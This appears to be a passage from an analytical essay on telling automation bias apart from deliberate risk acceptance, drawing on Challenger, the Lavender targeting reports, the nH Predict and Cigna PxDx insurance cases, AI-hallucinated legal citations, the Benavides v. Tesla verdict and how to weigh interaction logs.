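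The signed acceptance also covers only the risk it describes. According to the text AcqNotes reproduces, the standard requires someone to accept the revised risk if accident reports or user feedback later show that it is higher than first thought. The benefits agency was wrongly stopping 80 payments a month, 60 more than estimated, and nobody had accepted the additional 60.

### Did NASA gamble on Challenger?

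On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of the booster rockets, past the rubber O-rings meant to seal it. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had seen damaged O-rings after earlier flights. The evening before the launch, they advised NASA not to launch below 53°F, the joint temperature on the coldest previous launch. NASA managers challenged their evidence. Thiokol's managers then conferred among themselves, overruled their engineers and recommended a launch.

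The Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident, found the decision to launch "flawed". The officials who made it did not know about the recent O-ring problems, Thiokol's written advice against launching or the engineers' continuing opposition. The commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known. The most senior officials therefore approved the flight without accepting this risk, because nobody had told them about it.

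The case that managers further down gambled is stronger. The Rogers Commission found that NASA and Thiokol failed to recognise the joint's faults, then failed to fix them, and "finally treated it as an acceptable flight risk". NASA also played down the problem in briefings to management. Booster programme managers imposed a formal launch restriction in 1985 because of O-ring damage, then repeatedly waived it.

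The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the records of these decisions for *The Challenger Launch Decision*. She argued that managers had followed NASA's rules, including its rules for waivers, and believed the joint was safe enough, rather than knowingly gambling. The design was not supposed to allow any O-ring damage. When damage first appeared in 1981, engineers analysed it and decided that there was still a margin of safety. Because the shuttle had come back, they began to treat that amount of damage as normal, and they only had to extend the same argument a little to accept slightly worse damage. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

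The 24 successful flights before *Challenger*'s last one were poor evidence that the shuttle was safe. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. Even if the engineers were right, the chance of 24 successful flights in a row was about 79% (0.99^24), so those flights could hardly show which estimate was correct.

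NASA already had better evidence about the cold. The commission counted O-ring damage on all four flights with joint temperatures below 65°F, but on only three of the 20 warmer flights. Participants in the teleconference concentrated on flights with damage, and one of those was at 75°F, which made temperature seem less important. The NASA managers therefore had an argument for rejecting the warning, though a bad one. This fits a shared misjudgement better than a deliberate decision to accept the risk.

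Approval doesn't fully clear the people involved. Thiokol staff later testified that they had felt obliged to prove the Challenger launch unsafe, when they normally had to prove a launch safe. Reversing the burden of proof is a choice about which mistake to risk, even if nobody thought of it that way.

The same kinds of document would help in a dispute about an AI system.

| Document | Suggests a gamble | Suggests a shared misjudgement |
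|---|---|---|
| Reasons given for waivers | "The danger is real, but we can't delay" | A technical argument that the damage was within safe limits |
| Estimates of failure | Managers accepted a high estimate and went ahead | Managers sincerely used a very low one |
| Replies to warnings | No answer, or an answer about the schedule | A technical answer, even a poor one |
| Private notes and official briefings | Managers admitted doubts privately and hid them from superiors | Managers gave the same account in both |

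The last comparison is especially useful because people can write a technical justification for a decision they made for other reasons. The toned-down briefings are the hardest evidence to reconcile with Vaughan's view, but managers who sincerely thought a problem was minor might also have left it out of a briefing. Her main advantage over an interviewer is that she used documents written before the accident.

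### Lavender

The *Challenger* managers probably thought the risk was small, but commanders reportedly knew that about one in ten identifications by Lavender, an Israeli database for identifying targets in Gaza, was wrong. Fortune (2024) reported that *+972 Magazine* and its sister publication Local Call described the system in April 2024. According to the text reposted by Progressive Hub, their sources were six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets.

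According to *+972*, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked as militants and judged about 90% of the identifications correct. The army then authorised wide use of the system. In a passage quoted by Longreads (2024), the magazine reported that officers had sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists and did not have to examine the intelligence behind them. They often spent about 20 seconds on a target, checking only that the target was a man.

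In *Israel's lethal AI*, Nover cites a *Guardian* figure of 37,000 potential targets. At a 10% error rate, about 3,700 of them would not have been militants. A sample of several hundred can give a fair idea of the rate. If 30 names in a sample of 300 were wrong, the true rate would probably lie between 7% and 13%. But that estimate applies only to people selected in the same way as the sample. If the army later lowered the score needed to put someone on the list, a larger share of the added names would probably have been wrong.

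An investigator who had only the approval records would see officers accepting a machine's output within seconds and consulting no other evidence. That looks like complacency, but speed alone can't show what an officer believed. If *+972* is right, the officers knew the error rate and did as much checking as their commanders required, so their quick approvals carried out the commanders' decision to accept the errors. Checking that the target was male could not catch a man whom Lavender had wrongly marked.

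Some officers may have over-trusted Lavender as well. One told *+972* that he had more faith in a statistical mechanism than in a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. That could be a reasonable comparison, but such faith could also lead an officer to stop thinking about the one in ten identifications that were wrong.

The Israeli military disputed the report, saying that the data was only advisory and that people still made the key targeting decisions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources but, Nover notes, did not deny that it existed. If officers were supposed to review each target independently, one who approved a name after 20 seconds fell short of his duty, and over-trust is a plausible explanation. The order authorising Lavender's use, the report on the sample and the officers' written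 instructions would be strong evidence of which account is right.

In December 2024, the *New York Times* reported that an order issued on 7 October 2023 had let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike. Commanders had therefore explicitly accepted harm to bystanders. This doesn't prove that they accepted a 10% chance of choosing the wrong target, because permission to endanger civilians near a militant presupposes that the target is a militant. An officer could have known the limit of 20 and never considered that the strike might have no military purpose.

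### The 90% figure in the nH Predict lawsuit

In a lawsuit against the US insurer UnitedHealth, the two sides disagree about the error rate and about whether the software made the decisions. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth manages nursing-home care for people in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the US health programme for older people. naviHealth's nH Predict software forecasts how long a patient will need care by comparing their diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with those of six million others.

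Patients and their families sued in November 2023. One patient, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. According to the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), UnitedHealth stopped paying for his nursing-home care after about three weeks of coverage, although he was still weak and learning to balance again. His care then cost $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died a year later.

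The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth knew its model had a 90% error rate and used it anyway because few patients appeal. That would be a deliberate decision to profit from errors, which is worse than tolerating them. But the 90% is the share of appealed denials that were allegedly reversed. The plaintiffs state it "upon information and belief", meaning that they believe it but do not claim direct knowledge.

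People who appeal may have stronger cases than people who don't, so their success rate is a poor guide to all denials. For example, federal data show that 19 insurers denied 12% of requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. Patients and providers appealed 18% of those denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the ones appealed, according to PALTmed (2026). Out of 10,000 requests, that would mean 1,200 denials, 216 appeals and about 205 reversals.

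| Reversals as a share of | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Denials that someone appealed | 205 ÷ 216 | 95% |
| All denials | 205 ÷ 1,200 | 17% |
| All requests | 205 ÷ 10,000 | 2% |

Nobody reconsidered the other 984 denials, so even if every reversal corrected a mistake, the share of denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 17% to 99%. To narrow that range, someone would have to review a random sample of the denials that nobody appealed.

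The plaintiffs also state that only about 0.2% of patients appeal, but that figure comes from 2021 data on a different insurance market. In Medicare Advantage, patients or their providers appealed 11.5% of denials of prior authorization (an insurer's approval before treatment begins) in 2024, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*. Insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed denials. The large insurers covered by KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reversed 67% in 2025. KFF notes that a reversal may mean only that the first request lacked some paperwork.

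A reversed denial is also not necessarily an error by nH Predict, which forecasts the length of a stay. A fair test would compare its forecasts with the care that patients turned out to need. Comparing them with actual discharge dates would not be enough, because a patient who can't afford to stay may leave when the insurer stops paying. If that happened on the forecast date, the forecast would look accurate even if the patient had needed another month.

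UnitedHealth denies using the software to refuse care. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as a planning tool and states that only physicians can deny coverage, which they do without relying on it. The company says that care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, use its forecasts to prepare for discharge and help schedule reviews, and that they stopped using it for prior authorization in May 2023. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies the 90% figure, which it says appears to come from market-wide data.

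Puresource News reports that federal inspectors found insurers had reversed 97% of naviHealth's nursing-home denials when patients appealed. This figure may not help the plaintiffs, because the inspectors studied requests from June 2024, and the company says coordinators had stopped using nH Predict for prior authorization a year earlier. If that is true, the high reversal rate had some cause other than the software.

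Even by the company's account, nH Predict could have some influence. A short forecast could lead a coordinator to schedule an early review, so that a physician considers ending coverage sooner. The plaintiffs allege that employees had to keep stays within 1% of the forecast or face discipline, which UnitedHealth denies. On a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. An employee under that rule might follow a forecast without trusting it and without any real authority to accept the risk.

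The case may end without a finding on what UnitedHealth knew about errors. The judge dismissed most of the claims in 2025. Those that remain concern whether the company broke its promise that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. Even so, the documents that UnitedHealth has to disclose could answer much of the question. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued in March, a magistrate judge told it to produce records of:

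- nH Predict's development goals, and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions
- its oversight by the company's AI Review Board
- staff training, pay, evaluations and discipline

The board's papers could show whether anyone measured the errors and accepted them. The training records could show what employees knew, and the discipline records could show whether they were free to disagree. UnitedHealth must name the staff involved in denials for 300 members of the proposed class, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. It does not have to hand over the source code or the underlying data, which will make it harder for the plaintiffs to test the forecasts themselves.

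By early September, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota had not certified the case as a class action. Its *Minute Entry* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts. In November, UnitedHealth released an audit of how it develops the medical policies that guide approvals and denials. Parduhn (2026) points out in *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials* that the audit did not examine how the company applies those policies. The audit therefore can't supply the missing error rate.

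### Testing a claim that the organisation accepted the risk

When an organisation says that it knew about a system's errors and accepted them, a reviewer can ask four questions.

| Question | What follows if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Did anyone measure the error rate? | The organisation knew that errors were possible, but not how large a risk it was taking |
| Did the measurement cover the people and conditions in actual use? | The acceptance may not extend to the cases that went wrong |
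| Did the operators learn the rate? | They may have over-trusted a system whose errors their managers had accepted |
| Did the acceptance have limits and a date for review? | The organisation may be running a much larger risk than it agreed to |

A measurement of the error rate also has to cover the whole process, including the people who are supposed to catch mistakes. Uber apparently had no such measurement before the Tempe crash, and the head of the fraud unit relied on a guess.

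The people in a system's trial can differ from those it is later used on. Suppose the agency ran its trial on claimants with regular wages, and 5% of flags were wrong. It then extends the system to self-employed people, whose deposits vary from month to month, and 15% of their flags are wrong. The head of the unit has not accepted the 15% rate unless someone tells her about it and she approves the wider use.

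She could have protected claimants better by limiting her approval to one year and requiring a new decision if wrongly stopped payments reached 30 in any month. With an average of 20 a month, chance alone would push the count to 30 or more in only about 2% of months. The real figure was 80, so the limit would almost certainly have forced a new decision after the first month. But someone would have to count the mistakes by rechecking approved flags, because counting complaints would miss every claimant who never appealed.

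## How do courts decide what a person knew?

A signed acceptance of risk is fairly direct evidence of what an official agreed to. Courts often have to work out what someone knew without one. They have names for the main possibilities, and some of their methods for choosing between them would also work in a safety review.

### Four states of mind

The Model Penal Code, a 1962 template that many US states have drawn on, distinguishes negligence from recklessness by whether the person noticed the danger. A negligent person "should be aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk" but isn't, while a reckless person "consciously disregards" such a risk. Both require conduct that falls far below a reasonable standard.

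Many European legal systems also recognise dolus eventualis, in which a person foresees that harm may follow, doesn't want it, but accepts it and goes ahead. If the person sees the same danger but sincerely trusts that the harm won't happen, German courts treat them as merely negligent. On that view, someone with strong automation bias, who still trusts the system after seeing contrary evidence, would usually be negligent at most.

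Wilful blindness means avoiding knowledge on purpose. Under the Model Penal Code, people know a fact if they are aware of a high probability that it exists, unless they actually believe that it doesn't. That exception would protect an operator who sincerely trusted a system.

| State of mind | What the benefits analyst might have thought | Closest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | "Flags are almost never wrong" | Over-trust |
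| Recklessness | "This one may well be wrong, but I want to clear my queue" | Accepted risk |
| Dolus eventualis | "He may lose his flat, and I can live with that" | Accepted risk |
| Wilful blindness | "That letter probably clears him, so I won't open it" | Accepted risk, with an excuse prepared |

Automation bias corresponds only roughly to negligence, and deliberate risk acceptance only roughly to recklessness. An analyst who reasonably trusted the system is not negligent, and one who knowingly took a justified risk is not reckless. The legal category depends partly on whether the person judging thinks the risk was worth taking, as in a hospital's just culture scheme.

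### Why both kinds of operator may escape a war-crimes charge

The International Criminal Court sets a much higher standard. Article 30 of its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, requires intent and knowledge unless another rule provides otherwise. The accused must have meant to cause a result or known that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". In the *Bemba* case, the judges interpreted this as requiring near certainty, which rules out dolus eventualis. Zamani (2025) writes in *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* that the *Katanga* case reaffirmed that Article 30 excludes both dolus eventualis and recklessness.

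*Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility* (Antonio Coco, 2023) examines how over-trust affects a prosecution. In one example, a drone misidentifies a civilian car as an enemy military vehicle and prompts its operator for permission to fire. If the operator believes the identification, she doesn't know that the people in the car are civilians, so she can't intend to attack civilians. Her mistake only has to be honest, not reasonable, although a court may infer that she is lying if the mistake is wildly unreasonable.

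An operator who suspects that the car is civilian and approves the strike anyway may also escape liability, because suspicion falls short of near certainty. Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) asks whether an operator who missed the risk should be treated differently from one who foresaw it and proceeded. The answer depends on which standard the court applies.

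| Standard | Operator who over-trusted | Operator who accepted the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Intent and knowledge | Not guilty | Usually not guilty |
| Recklessness or dolus eventualis | Not guilty if she saw no risk | May be guilty |
| Negligence | May be guilty | May be guilty |

Some courts have used the middle standard. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia followed a commentary by the International Committee of the Red Cross in accepting recklessness as enough for the crime of attacking civilians. Another scholar has proposed counting wilful blindness as knowledge under Article 30, but Coco points out that the International Criminal Court had not endorsed this in any ruling, and that prosecutors might still be unable to prove intent.

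The question also applies to commanders. In one scenario in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, Coco (2026) describes a general who knows that an autonomous weapon has previously mistaken civilians for fighters. Under pressure for results, he dismisses the concerns and deploys the weapon, which destroys a school. A court could convict him as a direct perpetrator if recklessness were enough, but prosecutors would have a much harder case under Article 30 of the Rome Statute.

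Prosecutors might instead turn to command responsibility, under which a superior is liable for crimes he should have prevented. But that doctrine requires a subordinate who committed a crime, and a weapon can't commit one. If the human operators honestly trusted the weapon, they probably committed no crime either. Their over-trust could therefore protect a commander who knew much more than they did. In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) propose adapting command responsibility and the rules for accomplices to cases involving AI.

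The near-certainty test is also awkward to apply to an error rate. Suppose a commander authorises 1,000 strikes from a list that he knows is 10% wrong. He can say that the target of any single strike was probably lawful, but he should expect about 100 mistakes overall and can be practically certain of dozens. A court might therefore find knowledge if it looked at the whole campaign, but not if it looked at each strike separately. Even if it did find knowledge, prosecutors would have to prove that he intended civilians to be the object of attack.

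### Should the law reach people who took the risk?

Marta Bo, a researcher in international law, argued in 2021 that the intent requirement for such crimes should include some forms of risk-taking. According to the Asser Institute's *New publication autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute* (2021), she thought recklessness and dolus eventualis would better cover a person who knowingly accepts the risk of killing civilians in an AI-assisted attack. She acknowledged that most cases would not meet even these lower standards, because working with a machine changes what people notice and understand.

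In a later article, *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, Bo (2025) expects courts to focus more on whether the user could foresee and understand the risk. She wrote that nobody had yet been prosecuted for a war crime involving an AI-enabled targeting system, so the question remained untested.

Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law, disagrees that the accountability gap is a special objection to autonomous weapons. Heller (2023) argues that these weapons will eventually comply with the law of war better than human soldiers do. In passages that Bo quotes, Heller points out that a soldier who attacks a vehicle "genuinely believing it to be an enemy tank" commits no crime today. He thinks the gap matters only if it is larger than the one that already exists with human soldiers. Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the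 Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, adds that automation bias is harmful only when the machine's advice is inaccurate. When the advice is accurate, the greater danger is that a person ignores it.

This is a good argument against banning a weapon merely because its errors may go unpunished, but it is much less persuasive as a defence of someone who knew about the errors. Heller himself excuses the operator of a faulty missile only if the operator "did not suspect that it might malfunction". The general in Coco's scenario did suspect it, so he differs from the honestly mistaken soldier. The case for punishing recklessness can therefore hold even if Heller is right about the weapons.

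Extending the law to negligence is harder to justify. Coco suggests that lawmakers consider it, perhaps with lower sentences, because it would reach over-trusting operators and might make them more careful. But Bo warns that courts may blame the nearest human for a failure that began elsewhere. She notes that pilots remained responsible even as automated systems took over more of the flying. A negligence rule could similarly put the blame on operators whose commanders had given them 20 seconds per target.

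### Lawyers who filed invented cases

Courts have far more experience with lawyers who used AI for legal research. Language models sometimes invent court decisions, and a lawyer who doesn't look them up may cite them to a judge. The false citation alone doesn't show whether the lawyer trusted the tool or knew the citation might be false and used it anyway.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger sued an airline in New York over a knee injury. One of his lawyers, Steven Schwartz, did the research with ChatGPT, and a colleague signed the resulting filing on 1 March 2023. Two weeks later, the airline's lawyers told the court they couldn't find several of the cases it cited. Judge Kevin Castel ordered the passenger's lawyers to produce them. In late April, they filed what looked like extracts from the decisions, which ChatGPT had also invented.

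Schwartz testified that he had not thought ChatGPT could make up a case. When he could not find one of the cases it gave him, he assumed that it was unpublished or hard to access. This is believable as over-trust in March, when ChatGPT had been public for only three months. The San Francisco nurse who wondered whether her patient was in a research programme was similarly looking for a reason the computer might be right.

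By late April, the explanation was much weaker. Schwartz knew that the airline's lawyers couldn't find the cases, that Judge Castel wanted to see them, and that his own search had failed. Castel found that Schwartz was aware of a high probability that two of the cases did not exist and had consciously avoided confirming it. This is essentially wilful blindness, and it supported a finding of bad faith. Castel wrote that poor research alone would merely have been unreasonable.

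Other conduct counted against the lawyers. Schwartz had described ChatGPT as a supplement to his research, although it was his only source for the invented cases. His colleague had asked for more time by falsely claiming to be on holiday. Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, and said that the record would have looked quite different if they had admitted in March what they had done.

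Later rulings involved similar mistakes but different evidence about the lawyers:

- In *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025), a lawyer in Wyoming used his firm's own AI tool to find cases, and eight of the nine in his motion did not exist. He admitted the mistake and withdrew the motion. The judge asked whether a reasonable lawyer would have checked, which did not require a finding of bad faith. He fined the lawyer $3,000 and removed him from the case.
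- In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a lawyer in Alabama added unchecked citations from ChatGPT to two motions. He admitted it too, but his firm had a policy restricting the use of AI and had warned its staff about it. The judge treated his conduct as extreme recklessness, tantamount to bad faith. She reprimanded him and two colleagues and removed all three from the case, but did not sanction the firm.
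- In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue* (2026), a lawyer in New York kept filing false citations after warnings that earlier ones were wrong. The judge did not accept his explanations and entered a default judgment against his client.

The kinds of evidence that influenced these judges are not equally informative about what a lawyer believed.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
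| Someone had questioned these particular citations | The lawyer had a specific reason to doubt them | Whether he took the challenge seriously |
| The firm had a policy on AI | He knew, or had reason to know, that the tool could invent cases | Whether he suspected these ones |
| He did it again after a warning | He could no longer honestly think that checking was unnecessary | Whether he was disorganised rather than indifferent |
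| He gave false answers | He knew by then that something was wrong | What he believed when he filed |

A policy is the weakest of these kinds of evidence that a lawyer accepted the risk, because a lawyer can know that ChatGPT sometimes invents cases without suspecting a particular citation. Lawyers also have little reason to knowingly file an invented case, since they could look up the case in minutes and the other side will probably try to find it. So for a first offence, over-trust or inattention is often the more plausible explanation. Judges don't always have to decide what the lawyer knew, because the duty to check applies either way.

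### Benavides v. Tesla

A driver's state of mind was also at issue in a lawsuit against Tesla, but the jury had to judge the company as well. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was using Autopilot in a Model S in Key Largo, Florida. He drove through an intersection at about 62 mph while bending to look for a phone he had dropped, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). His car hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

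McGee testified that he had thought of Autopilot as a copilot that would help if he made a mistake. This supports over-trust. He had already settled with the plaintiffs, as Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* notes, so he had less money at stake than a defendant would. But he still had an obvious reason to say he had trusted the car rather than taken a chance, because that moved some of the blame from him to Tesla.

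The vehicle data helped both sides. Tesla emphasised that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic braking. If he expected the car to brake for him, he had misunderstood the effect of pressing the accelerator. He had also triggered Autopilot's warnings about inattention, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. Those warnings are some evidence that he knew he had to watch the road, but not that he knew the car wouldn't stop.

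Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash* reports that the plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding or losing data and video from the seconds before the crash. A forensic expert they hired recovered data from the car's computer. Tesla said it had made an honest mistake about whether the data existed. The records showed that Autopilot was steering and had not alerted McGee to take over. That fits his account of relying on the car, but he was looking for his phone and might have missed an alert anyway.

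In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%, according to Parameter's *Tesla (TSLA) Stock Federal Judge Upholds $243M Autopilot Crash Verdict*. The jury put the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $43 million. It also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages.

Jurors could have agreed on the 67% whether they thought McGee had trusted the car too much or had knowingly taken a risk, so the figure is not a finding about what he believed. The punitive damages reveal more about how the jury saw Tesla. Florida law allows them only on clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. It defines gross negligence as conduct so reckless that it amounts to conscious disregard of, or indifference to, people's safety. Carscoops reports that Tesla denied showing "reckless disregard for human life" and argued that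 the driver alone was to blame.

The verdict therefore comes close to a finding that Tesla accepted a risk to other people. But "indifference" could also describe a company that never worked out how often its drivers would look away. Uber apparently hadn't worked this out before the Tempe crash. To call Tesla's conduct risk acceptance in ISO's sense, a reviewer would still need to know what its managers had considered.

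Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed, and business groups backed the appeal in July, arguing that the punitive award was excessive and that the verdict would make carmakers adopt features that are not industry standard. The appeal was still pending in August, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026).

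### What a safety review can borrow

The most useful lesson of *Mata* is to ask what the person knew at each decision. Suppose the benefits analyst approves the flag in March. In April the claimant complains and mentions his sister's loan, and the analyst confirms the flag without opening the file. Over-trust may well explain the first decision, but it explains the second less well, because by then she had a specific reason to doubt this flag and an easy way to check it.

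Reviewers can also use Coco's point about unreasonable mistakes. The analyst's claim that she thought flags were never wrong is hard to believe if she had corrected three that week. It is plausible if nobody had ever told her about a wrong flag, even though her belief was badly mistaken.

False answers need more caution, because an analyst who falsely claims to have read the letter may be hiding a risk she took knowingly, but she may also be ashamed of having trusted the system, or misremember what she did. A judge can punish the lie itself, but a reviewer who wants to prevent the next wrong approval still has to find out what the analyst believed when she gave this one.

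Courts also have to decide cases when the evidence is poor, and they do so by placing the burden of proof on one side. If prosecutors can't prove that an operator was reckless, the court acquits her. An acquittal doesn't establish that she over-trusted the system, so a reviewer shouldn't treat it as evidence for that explanation.

What a court finds also depends on the standard of proof. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 70% chance that the analyst knew the flag was doubtful and a 30% chance that she trusted it. A civil court would find that she knew, because that is more likely than not. A criminal court would have far too much doubt to convict. An agency that disciplined everyone in her position would be wrong about three in ten of them. The agency could still put the letter on the screen beside the flag and change how analysts handle doubtful cases, because neither step depends on knowing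 which explanation is right.

The idea of wilful blindness is useful for reviewing managers as well as operators. The head of the fraud unit might have refused a recheck of approved flags because she suspected the error rate would force her to suspend the system, or because the agency couldn't spare the staff. A court deciding whether to punish her would need to know which reason she had. The review should try to find out, but it can recommend the recheck either way.

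## What can interaction logs prove?

Courts often infer what a person knew from what that person did and when. Many AI-assisted workflows automatically keep an interaction log of what the system showed a person, what the person opened, changed and approved, and when. But some log entries are equally likely whether the person over-trusted the system or knowingly accepted a risk, so they can't help a reviewer tell which happened.

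### How much should one entry count?

A reviewer can weigh a log entry in the same way as the supposed signs of a bomber in Kabul, by asking how much more often it would appear under one explanation than the other. In this illustration, all the numbers are invented. The reviewer of the benefits analyst's case starts at even odds, which means she thinks over-trust and accepted risk equally likely. She then updates the odds of accepted risk with each entry:

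new odds = old odds × (chance of the entry if the analyst accepted the risk ÷ chance of the entry if she over-trusted the system)

The log shows that the analyst approved the flag in five seconds, which may be good evidence that she didn't check. But if 70% of approvals are that quick under both automation bias and deliberate risk acceptance, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the odds between the two explanations stay even.

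The log also shows that the system warned her that the deposits might be a loan, and that she dismissed the warning and typed a reason. The reviewer estimates that 60% of analysts who accepted the risk would have done this, compared with 5% of those who over-trusted the system, since few people justify a decision they think is obviously right. The odds that she accepted the risk are now 12 to 1 (0.60 ÷ 0.05), or a probability of about 92%.

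That result holds only if the analyst chose to type something. If the warning won't close until she enters a reason, analysts who trusted the flag will enter one too. If she pasted the same sentence into every case that week, the sentence is very weak evidence about this case.

| Entry in the log | Chance if she accepted the risk | Chance if she over-trusted | Odds of accepted risk, from an even start |
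|---|---|---|---|
| Approval in five seconds | 70% | 70% | 1 to 1 |
| Warning dismissed, with a reason she chose to type | 60% | 5% | 12 to 1 |
| Warning dismissed, with a reason the form required | 60% | 40% | 1.5 to 1 |
| Warning dismissed, with a sentence she pasted everywhere | 30% | 30% | 1 to 1 |

The wording of the reason also matters. "Could be a loan, but we need to clear the queue" is strong evidence that she saw the risk, while "income mismatch confirmed" fits over-trust better. The conclusion also depends on the starting odds. If the reviewer had initially thought over-trust four times as likely as accepted risk, the voluntary reason would shift the odds to only 3 to 1 in favour of accepted risk.

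In practice, the reviewer would be guessing at these percentages. She could improve her guesses by checking how often other analysts type reasons when they don't have to. She should also try a less favourable figure. If 20% of over-trusting analysts would have typed a reason, the odds fall from 12:1 to 3:1.

### Comparing the common traces

| Trace | If the analyst over-trusted | If she accepted the risk | Does it separate them? |
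|---|---|---|---|
| Time before approval | Short, because checking seems pointless | Short if she had already decided, longer if she hesitated | Barely |
| Evidence opened | Often little | Sometimes the document that raised the doubt | Somewhat |
| Share of outputs accepted | High | High, if she thinks some errors are tolerable | Hardly at all |
| Warnings dismissed | Most of them, whatever they say | This one, after reading it | Only by comparison with other warnings |
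| Reasons typed | None, or "confirmed" | The risk, and why she ran it | Yes, if voluntary and specific |
| Changes over a shift | Less checking after a long run of correct flags | Less checking as a deadline approaches | Slightly |

If the log shows that the analyst never opened the letter, over-trust is more likely, but she may have known that one flag in twenty is wrong and decided not to look. Accepted risk becomes more plausible if she did open it, though the spacecraft experiments showed that people can open evidence without taking it in. The order of events can also help. If she opened the letter, then the rules on referring doubtful flags, and then approved the flag, she probably had a doubt, though she might still have resolved it wrongly.

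A dismissed warning is easier to interpret alongside the others the same person received. If she closed 300 warnings that month in under a second each, this one was probably part of a habit. If she usually acted on warnings but spent half a minute on this one before dismissing it, she more likely dismissed it deliberately. Typed reasons need a similar comparison, because people may enter anything that closes the window, as the doctors in Riyadh did.

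Changes in checking over a shift are hard to interpret because people also get tired. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for security screening, describes a study in which airport screeners got worse at detecting threats after ten minutes when their workload was high. Ten minutes is too short for them to develop much new trust in the equipment. Fatigue is a good explanation if an analyst's checking recovers after each break, but if it is still low the next morning, she may have changed her mind about how much checking the flags need.

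### 1.2 seconds per denial

The time reviewers take to approve a system's output became a public issue in 2023, when ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis"), a claims tool at the US health insurer Cigna. The software checks whether the patient's diagnosis is one for which Cigna considers the test or treatment necessary. If it isn't, a company doctor signs the denial. According to internal documents, doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

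The volume alone makes it very unlikely that doctors studied each claim. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in those two months. At a minute each, that would have taken about 2,000 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work.

But the average doesn't measure how long anyone looked at a particular claim, because doctors signed denials in batches. One former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that signing 50 took about ten seconds, or 0.2 seconds each. A short time isn't always a sign of carelessness. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* explains that airport screeners decide within seconds whether a bag is harmless. Screeners can see the X-ray image, though, while former Cigna employees said that doctors using PxDx did not see the patient's records, so spending longer on the same screen would not have helped much.

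The 1.2 seconds also can't show what the doctors believed. Some may have thought the list of accepted diagnoses was nearly always right. Two former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that they thought the system was unfair to patients, so a doctor could distrust it and still work there. As with the 20-second reviews reported for Lavender, the speed may mainly reflect what managers had asked for.

Managers' documents are better evidence of a deliberate decision. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list. A company presentation estimated that this would deny more than 17,800 claims a year that Cigna had previously paid, save about $2.4 million and "create a negative customer experience". Cigna added the test. Another document estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial. A former executive who helped conceive the system said that colleagues had worried about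 a "legal gray zone", but the legal department approved the idea.

So Cigna knowingly accepted unhappy customers and some legal uncertainty. It is less clear that the company accepted a known rate of wrong denials, because none of the documents ProPublica describes includes an estimate of how many denied patients needed the test. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor whose $350 vitamin D test Cigna refused to cover, won his case before an independent reviewer, but one reversal doesn't establish an error rate.

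Cigna told reporters it was "incorrect" that PxDx let doctors reject claims without examining them. In a longer reply, Cigna wrote that it used PxDx for only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that it automatically paid 94% of the claims reviewed, and that medical directors reviewed the mismatches. It said the software simply matched codes, without algorithms or AI. If a mismatch nearly always means the test was unnecessary or the code was wrong, a quick denial is easier to defend, especially since the patient's doctor can resubmit the claim with a different code. But the 94% figure covers claims that Cigna paid, so it can't show whether the other 6% deserved denial.

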